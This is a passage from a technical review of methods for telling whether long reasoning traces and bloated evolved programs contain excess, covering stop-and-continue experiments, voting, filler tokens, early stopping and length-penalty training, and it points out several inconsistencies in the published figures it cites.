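| DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-parameter version | 91.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 words |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84.4% | 8,898 words |

They interpret an unusually long trace from either version of DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling. They think long traces from QwQ and Qwen3 are habitual and do little harm. However, differences in problem difficulty alone could produce the steep declines, because the groups mix easy and hard problems.

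The token limit may also have contributed to the difference between the models. Zhai and colleagues give a limit of 8,192 tokens for every model, but Qwen3's longest group averaged more words than that many tokens could hold, so the limit evidently did not apply to Qwen3 in the same way. If it cut off DeepSeek-R1's longest traces before they reached an answer, some of the difference comes from the experimental setup.

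Zhai and colleagues kept only the DeepSeek-R1 responses that were no longer than the median for their difficulty level. These responses were 87.6% accurate, compared with 79.8% for all responses. This shows that shorter responses are more often right, but not that the longer ones would have been right if the model had written less.

Comparing responses to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 responses per question from each of four models. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 55.5% on three mathematics competitions, but scored 60.0% when they used only its shortest response to each question and 37.8% when they used only its longest. The researchers excluded responses that ran out of tokens while thinking, so unfinished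 reasoning can't explain the gap.

Even among responses to the same problem, length may be a symptom of an error rather than its cause. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and also found that longer ones were less accurate. In the longer responses, the model had typically made a serious early mistake, such as choosing the wrong solution path, and it rarely recovered. Stopping these responses sooner would save tokens but wouldn't correct the mistake.

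Responses can also be too short. In *To Think or Not to Think*, on questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked close to the average length of the correct responses, or slightly below it, and was lower for much shorter or much longer responses. On the easiest and hardest questions, accuracy varied little with length.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares responses that follow the same plan. Without this restriction, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. With the plan fixed, the effect of length on MATH-500 accuracy was close to zero for every independently trained reasoning model. This suggests that padding a plan with more words neither helps nor harms. But if longer thinking helps a model find a better plan, this comparison doesn't measure that benefit.

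### Stopping and continuing from the same point

An investigator can avoid these problems by setting the length of a trace instead of observing it. The model continues from the same partial trace in two versions, answering immediately in one and reasoning further in the other. Both versions share the question and any early mistakes, so a difference in accuracy comes from the further reasoning or from the method of stopping.

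Predicting whether a trace will end correctly isn't enough to decide whether it should stop. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) points out that two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Continuing lowers accuracy in the first and raises it in the second.

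One study found 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 would answer correctly if stopped, and sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and the losses came mostly from a few problems.

Zhou, Rong and Lin chose these points without looking at how the original traces ended. Choosing them in hindsight would have exaggerated the harm. For 12 of the points, the original trace ended with a wrong answer, but new continuations from those points kept the correct answer 48% of the time.

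The 3.6 points measure only harm, because every trace started from a correct answer. Measuring the net effect also requires traces whose current answer is wrong. Many published curves include both kinds by plotting accuracy among the traces still running at each length, but that group changes as traces finish. If three of four running traces have the right answer and two of those three then finish, accuracy among the running traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

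Zhou, Rong and Lin split the change in such a curve into two parts:

change in the curve = change in the answers of traces that keep running + change in which traces are running

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the curve fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but those that stopped were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the curve by 16.8 points. For a 7-billion-parameter version, these two effects were +20.0 and −24.4 points. The pattern held in six small models, except that one model's curve rose. A falling curve of this kind is therefore not evidence that thinking longer makes answers worse.

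Using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point for every trace in a separate test set raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, but saved 39% of the tokens. In these models, excess length mainly wastes tokens and seldom causes errors.

Later reasoning that looked unnecessary in most of the original traces can also protect against errors that are rare in them. Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction that gave a wrong answer at 90 of the points with a correct answer. The model was right only 32% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time if it continued reasoning, almost as often as without the false correction (94.4%).

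Forcing a model to stop reasoning at several different lengths shows how its accuracy changes with length. The same extra length can help one version of a model and harm another. In *ThinkBit* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.2% after 1,000 thinking tokens to 90.0% after 16,000, while a heavily compressed copy of the model peaked at 45.8% after 4,000 tokens and fell to 37.2% after 16,000.

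Forcing an answer also separates failing to finish from failing to solve the problem. Another compressed copy scored 41.4% when it had to answer after 16,000 tokens, but 27.8% with up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer. Much of that drop probably came from traces that never finished, so the two scores alone don't show how much of it, if any, came from the extra thinking.

Unfinished reasoning can also produce misleading gains. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than 6% on short factual questions when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often left the reasoning incomplete. On the same kinds of task, o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort settings, with almost no change in accuracy.

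The wording of a forced stop can also affect the answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) forces the stop with a standard phrase that mentions limited time, and repeats the test with only the marker that ends thinking. A difference between the two results would come from the mention of limited time rather than the number of thinking tokens.

A large gain when only the thinking limit changes is good evidence that the additional computation is useful. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on the same 216 rounds of a team game about a bomb with different thinking limits. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of rounds with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Most of the traces produced without a limit may still contain excess, but limiting them all to 4,096 tokens would roughly halve the success rate.

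The game also shows why the type of failure matters, because more thinking helped teams act in time without making their actions more accurate. Raising the thinking limit from zero to 4,096 tokens cut the rounds that ran out of time from 75 to 41, but rounds lost to a wrong action rose from 97 to 109.

### Forcing a model to continue

Researchers often test longer traces by adding the word "Wait" when a model would otherwise stop. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy could eventually fall as this method raised the minimum number of thinking tokens. But "Wait" also suggests doubt, and the model would not have written the text that follows on its own. A decline therefore shows that forced continuation can reduce accuracy, but not that the model's ordinary traces are too long.

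In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used forced stops and continuations to test budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% to a peak of 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They attribute the decline to overthinking and report that after about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

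Their figures don't support that turning point. They report 142 repaired answers and 31 spoiled ones between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net gain of 111 correct answers on 60 problems. The net gain can't exceed 60, even if some answers change several times. The accuracies also don't fit the described method, which produces one fixed answer per problem. The number of correct answers should therefore be whole, but 55.8% of 60 is 33.5. The pattern of large early gains and small later ones is plausible, but the 0.9-point decline is weak evidence of harm.

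Accuracy again fell with length in 312 responses where the model naturally wrote more than 8,000 tokens, from 52.1% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000 to 16,000. But the model may have written more because the problems were harder, so this comparison can't confirm that the extra thinking caused the errors.

Forced continuation may also add less text than the budget suggests. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), the method added only about 2,600 tokens per response at a budget of roughly 64,000. Accuracy levelled off by 16,000 tokens on mathematics and science questions and by 32,000 on programming tasks. As with *ReasonLab*, the flat curve is weak evidence about the value of tokens the models never wrote.

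Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built five main tasks to look for this effect and found it in some combinations of task and model. But on standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. An investigator therefore can't assume that long traces lower accuracy on ordinary questions because they did on questions designed to expose the effect.

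### Several short attempts and a vote

A gain from a longer trace doesn't show that the model needed one long line of reasoning. The same tokens might have done as much in several short attempts, with the most common answer winning. A matched-budget comparison tests this, and adding a single short attempt shows whether the additional tokens help at all. With invented figures, for attempts of 2,000 tokens and a long trace of 6,000, the results might be:

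| One short attempt | Three short attempts and a vote | One long trace | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | The additional tokens add nothing in either form |
| 70% | 78% | 75% | More computation helps, but voting uses it better |
| 70% | 72% | 80% | The long trace achieves something that voting doesn't |

Only the row with 70% throughout would justify calling the 4,000 extra tokens excess. In the row where voting beats the long trace, the long trace still scored 5 points higher than one short attempt.

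How much voting helps depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of being right on every question, at least two out of three attempts are right 78.4% of the time. If the model always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the others, voting leaves accuracy at 70%. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so an investigator has to run the attempts to find out how much voting helps.

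Hassid and colleagues compared ordinary voting with a method that runs several attempts in parallel and stops the rest once the shortest ones finish. The token count includes the abandoned attempts. With this method, a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 57% accuracy on the mathematics competitions using about 60% of the tokens that ordinary voting needed. Voting among the three shortest attempts beat ordinary voting at every budget.

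These savings are relative to voting, not to a single response. The shortest of 20 responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5,791 tokens, but running all 20 until the shortest finishes takes about 116,000 tokens. A single response averaged 11,218 tokens, so the 4.5-point gain from choosing the shortest took about ten times as much computation.

Other comparisons favour multiple attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that parallel attempts raised accuracy more consistently than forcing one trace to continue. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), voting generally gave the best results on AIME 2024, and the shortest response beat the longest for most models. These results show that a single long trace is often a poor use of a large budget, but not that its later steps could be deleted without changing its accuracy.

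### Replacing the reasoning with filler

An investigator can also use filler tokens to test a whole habit, such as checking. In the example of 1,000 questions, the investigator would keep each first solution and replace the 1,000-token check with 1,000 dots. If accuracy was 85% without the checks, 90% with them and 87% with the dots, computation alone would account for 2 of the 5 points gained, and the content of the checks for the other 3.

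The result is easier to interpret when filler helps than when it doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro's gain from counting tokens, for instance, can't have come from reasoning in the added text. But a model that can't use dots for computation may still benefit from the computation it does while producing ordinary words. Unfamiliar filler can also lower accuracy, as Lanham and colleagues found, which makes the text it replaced look more valuable than it was.

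### Rewards that ignore length

Zhai and colleagues argue that training on correctness alone makes overthinking optimal. Their proof uses a simplified model in which a question requires K successful advances. At each step, the policy, which is the rule that decides what to write, chooses one of three actions:

- advance, which succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier steps
- idle, which makes no progress and includes all checking
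- stop, which ends the trace

The reward is 1 if at least K advances succeed by the end of the trace and 0 otherwise, regardless of its length. According to the theorem, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

The proof starts with any policy that has a finite expected length. If it makes M attempts to advance, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^M. This is greater than zero, so the policy sometimes gives a wrong answer. A second policy copies the first but continues until K advances have succeeded. It always succeeds eventually, so it earns a higher reward.

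But the second policy also has a finite expected length, because it needs at most K/p additional attempts on average. For example, with K = 2 and p = 0.5, a policy can keep trying until it has two successes. It is always right and takes four attempts on average. This contradicts the theorem, because the policy is optimal and its expected length is finite. The mistake in the proof is the formula (1 − p)^M, which doesn't apply when a policy uses its successes to decide when to stop.

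The theorem does hold if the policy can't tell which attempts have succeeded. It then has to choose the number of attempts in advance, and one more always raises the chance of success. With K = 2 and p = 0.5, that chance is 25% after two attempts, 69% after four, 96% after eight and 99.97% after sixteen. The additional attempts bring real gains with diminishing returns, so they aren't excess. If each attempt subtracted 0.01 from the reward, the ninth would still increase the expected reward, but the tenth would reduce it.

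Real reasoning models are probably somewhere in between, since they can recognise some correct answers but not all. The theorem's model also leaves out two effects that matter for the diagnosis. It counts checking as idle, so a check can't repair an answer, and it assumes that no step can spoil one. Results from Kang and colleagues and from Zhou, Rong and Lin show that steps can do both.

A reward that ignores length also doesn't favour adding idle steps over stopping once the answer is right. If traces have a maximum length, idle steps can lower the reward by leaving less room for useful attempts. The argument gives a reason why training may fail to remove excess steps, but it isn't evidence that a long trace contains any.

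### Which designs identify a real gain

Real gains do mislead measures that look only at finished, correct traces, because those measures ignore the errors that later reasoning prevented. The designs differ in what they can establish:

| Design | What it identifies | Main source of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct responses that were right at first | How often later text only confirmed an answer | Leaves out most of the value of checking |
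| First against final accuracy | Net gain from text after the first answer | Mistakes in locating the first answer |
| Accuracy by length across questions | Which responses are likely to be wrong | Difficulty and unfinished traces |
| Accuracy by length within a question | Whether longer attempts fail more often | Early mistakes that cause both length and errors |
| Stopping and continuing from the same point | Effect of further reasoning | Wording of the forced stop |
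| Forced continuation | Effect of thinking past the usual end | Text the model would not have written |
| Equal-budget voting | Whether one long trace is the best use of tokens | Treating a better alternative as proof of excess |
| Filler in place of reasoning | Whether computation alone can produce the gain | Models that can't use filler |

For most diagnoses, the best choice is to compare stopping with continuing from the same point, as long as the starting points include wrong answers as well as right ones. Counting repairs and spoiled answers question by question also makes the comparison more precise. In the example of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 5-point gain is 0.8 points when both conditions use the same questions, but it would be about 1.5 points with two separate sets of 1,000.

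Even when checking produces a net gain, some of its tokens may be excess. If halving the length of the checks left the numbers of repaired and spoiled answers unchanged, 500 of the 1,000 tokens per question would be excess, and each additional correct answer would take 10,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Testing several lengths from the same starting point can show where the gain stops growing, and the marginal return at each length shows whether the extra tokens are worthwhile.

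## Checking a diagnosis by removing the suspected excess

If part of a program or trace is excess, cutting it should leave performance on new data unchanged. To check a diagnosis, the investigator uses one set of inputs to decide what to cut, then measures performance after the cut on inputs that were not used in the decision. Reusing the first set proves little, because if a deletion test kept only the cuts that did no harm on the training cases, rerunning those cases will show no harm either.

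Simplifying a finished program or stopping a trace early removes suspected excess without changing the process that produced it. Stripping idle code during evolution, or training a model to write less, also changes what the process produces next, so the result may reflect the new process more than the original excess.

### Simplifying a finished program

Two cuts that leave a program's output unchanged on the training data can have different effects on new data. In the fourteen-node program x·x + (max(x, |x|) + (1 + 0·x)), either x or |x| can replace max(x, |x|) without changing the output at the five training points. At x = −2, however, using x gives the correct value, 3, while using |x| gives 7, the same as the original program.

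Replacing max(x, |x|) with x also shows how a cut can preserve a program's behaviour on the training data and improve its results on unseen data. Helmuth and colleagues found that such simplification can significantly improve generalisation.

Helmuth and colleagues also report that smaller evolved programs tend to generalise better across a range of programming problems. This correlation is weaker evidence for simplification than comparing each program with its own shortened version. For example, a program with a separate rule for every training case is long and fails on new cases, but simplification can't fix it because each rule is needed for some training case.

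The investigator should count both the programs that simplification repairs and those it breaks. Suppose 60 of 100 evolved programs pass the unseen tests before simplification and 62 pass afterwards. If simplification repaired two programs and broke none, nearly all the deleted code was idle or harmful. If it repaired twelve and broke ten, the deleted code affected at least 22 programs.

A shorter program can be worth having even if its accuracy stays the same. Spector and Helmuth point out that oversized programs are hard for people to interpret and maintain, and the survey *Simplification of genetic programs* links bloat to the problem of producing models people can understand.

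### Removing introns during evolution

Code that is useless in a finished program may have been useful during the run. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, cite an earlier observation that pruning introns in every generation significantly lowers performance, though they give no figures. They suggest that the introns protected useful code from crossover. In the earlier example of Nordin and Banzhaf's formula, this protection more than doubled the number of surviving copies.

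Ratle and Sebag tried to prevent the growth instead of pruning it. Their system builds formulas from grammar rules, such as one that replaces an expression with two expressions joined by an operator. It stores a weight for each rule and uses the weights to build 500 new formulas each generation. It then raises the weights of rules used in the two best formulas and lowers the weights of rules used in the two worst. It has no crossover and carries the weights, not a population, from one generation to the next. Ratle and Sebag reasoned that if introns were useful in themselves, the system would either produce them or perform much worse.

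The task was to find the law for how far a spring and a damper, connected in parallel, move under a constant force. Average formula size stayed almost constant over 20 runs, whereas with standard genetic programming it fell at first and then rose exponentially. A version with separate weights for each level of the tree found the law in 5 of the 20 runs, while a version with one set of weights never found it exactly. The paper reports that even the simpler version was more efficient than an earlier grammar-based system with crossover, but doesn't show those results.

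This is evidence that a search can work without runaway growth, though it comes from a single problem. It doesn't contradict the observation about pruning, because without crossover introns have nothing to protect against. Constant size also doesn't rule out idle code. The five successful formulas matched the law only after algebraic simplification, so some may have contained redundant parts.

To isolate the effect of pruning, an investigator could start three runs from the same population: one without pruning, one that prunes every generation, and one that prunes only the final program. Comparing them after equal numbers of evaluations shows how pruning affects the search. Comparing them after equal computing time also accounts for short programs running faster, so pruning could look worse than no pruning in the first comparison but better in the second.

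### Stopping a trace early

Stopping early leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it tests fairly directly whether the last part of a trace was excess. But a practical stopping rule has to work without access to the correct answer, and a bad rule can fail even when a trace contains much excess. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested a rule that stops when consecutive trial answers agree. With a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the rule saved 82% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 58.0% to 35.1%.

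PUMA, the paper's proposed method, is more cautious. A small model compares each step with the previous one and flags steps that add little. PUMA stops the trace only if the reasoning model gives the same trial answer at two flagged steps, with high and stable confidence. A fallback can also stop traces that keep repeating themselves after 50 steps.

Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved an average of 26.2% of the tokens, including those used for trial answers, without lowering average accuracy. That average gives every benchmark equal weight, although some have far more questions than others. Counting questions changes the result for the 7-billion-parameter model:

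| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, PUMA | Change in correct answers | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90.0% | 89.6% | −2 | 38.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 60.0% | +3 | 30.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3% | 46.7% | +1 | 29.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 0 | 4.0% |
| OlympiadBench | About 670 | 57.6% | 55.6% | About −13 | 43.2% |
| Average of benchmarks | | 58.0% | 60.2% | | |
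| All questions together | About 1,430 | 67.3% | 66.5% | About −11 | 35.6% |

The number of OlympiadBench questions is estimated from the published token savings, which are weighted by benchmark size. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points because three more correct answers on AIME 2024 outweighed about 13 fewer on OlympiadBench. The averages for two other models also rose, by 0.4 and 0.8 points, even though their accuracy over all questions fell by about 0.6 and 0.8 points.

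Losses this small could be due to chance, and so could the gains on AIME. The paper describes its results as averages over three runs, but every AIME score for these three models equals a whole number of questions out of 30, which would be unlikely for so many three-run averages.

Some of the savings also came from traces that were going to fail. Without the fallback, PUMA saved 22.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tokens instead of 35.6%. Across three models, 53% to 68% of the traces that the fallback stopped would have ended with a wrong answer. Stopping them saves tokens but doesn't confirm that successful traces contain excess.

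*TRACES* labels each step with a classifier and stops the model when checks and conclusions have become common relative to steps that restate the problem or recall definitions. This saved 20% to 50% of the tokens on standard benchmarks, with comparable accuracy. On the harder BeyondAIME and IMO AnswerBench, it saved 10% to 37%, but accuracy fell by 4% to 14% on BeyondAIME and by 1.8% to 5.5% on IMO AnswerBench. A more cautious threshold reduces these losses but saves fewer tokens. The main experiments applied the rule to finished traces, so they measured which tokens it would cut but not how much time it would save.

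### Training a model to write less

Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ-32B-Preview to each training problem, cut each correct response off after its second correct solution, and trained the model to prefer the shortest of these shortened responses to the longest original one. In their results table, this reduced tokens on MATH-500 by 44.7%, from 2,408 to 1,331, while accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.8%. They report the MATH-500 reduction as 48.6% with accuracy maintained, but 48.6% matches the table's figures for ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems.

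They also tried cutting the training responses after the first correct solution. MATH-500 responses then averaged 1,016 tokens, but accuracy fell to 91.0%. Keeping the second solution recovered 1.8 of the 2 lost points and added about 315 tokens per response. This suggests that a model trained to stop at the first correct answer loses some accuracy, even though outcome efficiency counts everything after that answer as excess. The evidence is limited, since 1.8 points is only nine questions. On AIME 2024, the version trained with two solutions got one fewer question right than the original model.

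More recent methods penalise particular parts of a trace. Chang and colleagues penalise only the text after the final answer first appears. A correct response gets a reward of 1 − β × (tokens after that point), and a wrong one gets 0. With β = 0.0002, a tail of 1,400 tokens lowers the reward from 1 to 0.72.

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using its attention heads, which control how much each new token draws on earlier ones. When a model writes its final answer, a few of these heads draw mostly on steps that other language models had labelled essential. The training rewards correct, short responses, but gives less credit to steps that receive little attention from these heads and doesn't penalise steps that receive a lot.

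Both methods used versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the two papers averaged different sets of mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Model size | Accuracy before and after | Mean tokens before and after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 44.7% → 52.0% | 5,195 → 2,449 | 53% |
| Chang and colleagues | 7 billion | 55.2% → 61.6% | 4,931 → 2,137 | 57% |
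| Nie and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 54.5% → 61.8% | 8,005 → 3,114 | 61% |
| Nie and colleagues | 7 billion | 70.2% → 73.1% | 6,561 → 2,922 | 55% |

Chang and colleagues report relative gains of 16.3% and 11.5%, or about 7 and 6 percentage points. They also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which hurts a model that writes at length. On AIME 2024, their training raised the larger model's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.0%. With a longer limit, Nie and colleagues measured the same model at 52.9% before any training. The two setups may differ in other ways, but much of the apparent gain could come from finishing within the limit. Testing the model before and after training with a generous limit would show whether the training had reduced its ability on hard questions.

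Nie and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that penalises the length of the whole response. The simpler method reached slightly higher accuracy, 62.2% and 73.7%, with 4,046 and 4,233 tokens. Targeting particular steps therefore saved another 23% to 31% of the tokens but doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy.

### What to measure besides average accuracy

**Hard questions.** Questions that the original model rarely solves need a separate result, because easy ones can dominate an average. It also helps to check whether the model solves a question at least once in several attempts. Nie and colleagues ran the smaller model 128 times on each AIME question. The trained model was at least as likely as the original to solve a question at least once, for nearly every number of attempts they considered. This suggests that shortening the traces didn't eliminate many of the solutions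 that the model found only occasionally.

**Unfamiliar tasks.** A model trained on short mathematical traces may also write less on subjects where it needs the extra text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* used PUMA's stopping points to train a model on mathematics. One version used 48.8% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 63.0% to 64.1%. But its accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 49.0% to 45.0%. It answered eight fewer of those questions correctly, and five more on the two mathematics benchmarks.

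Nie and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, but they found no such loss on code, science or general knowledge. However, their table gives identical token counts for the larger model on the code and science tests, so at least one of those figures is probably a copying error.

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time before training and 75% afterwards. Overall accuracy might not change if the model's other answers had become more accurate, but users could no longer rely on its confidence.

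Early stopping also depends on calibration. PUMA normally requires a confidence above 0.98 to stop a trace, but only 69% to 72% of the traces it stopped this way were right both with and without the stop. Most of the others were probably wrong either way. This confidence is the model's average probability for the tokens in the answer, so 0.98 doesn't mean the answer has a 98% chance of being right.

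**Recovery from errors.** As Nie and colleagues trained their model, phrases such as "Wait", which often introduce a check, became much rarer. If some of those checks corrected mistakes, the trained model may recover from errors less often. An investigator can test this by inserting the same errors into partial traces and having the models from before and after training continue them. Taking half of the traces from each model prevents either from having the advantage of continuing only its own writing.

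### What a retrained model's short traces can't show

If a model does well with short traces after retraining, it may have learned to solve the questions differently. Its success doesn't show that the original model could have left out the same text.

The results from Chang and colleagues suggest that this happens. Before training, about 40% of the text in the smaller model's completed traces came after the final answer first appeared. Removing all of that text would have shortened the traces by about 40%, but after training, responses were 53% shorter, and 14% of the remaining reasoning still came after the answer. The model therefore probably also wrote less before reaching its answer, although the penalty didn't apply to that text.

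Training can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* includes a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without pressure to write less. Its average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.8%, and it used slightly more tokens than the original. With PUMA's stopping points and a reward for shorter traces, accuracy reached 67.0% with 34.9% fewer tokens. Most of the 4-point gain might therefore have come from the additional training alone. A gain of this kind can hide a loss from shorter traces, as in this invented example:

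| | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 74%, after cutting its own traces |
| Retrained model | 84%, trained without a length penalty | 80%, trained with a length penalty |

Cutting the original model's traces lowers its score by 6 points, and the retrained model scores 4 points lower with the length penalty than with the same training without it. Comparing only the original model's long traces with the retrained model's short ones hides both losses, because both score 80%, and makes the missing text look useless.

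The only way to test whether the original model needed the text is to cut it from that model's own traces. Nie and colleagues took AIME 2024 traces that had ended correctly, deleted the 30% of steps that received the least attention, and had the model write a final solution from the rest. This had little effect on the share of questions the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, while deleting the 30% that received the most attention lowered it. The result supports the diagnosis, but this measure can miss a large drop in accuracy. If the model's chance of solving a question on each attempt fell from 50% to 20%, it would still solve that question at least once in 32 independent attempts more than 99.9% of the time.
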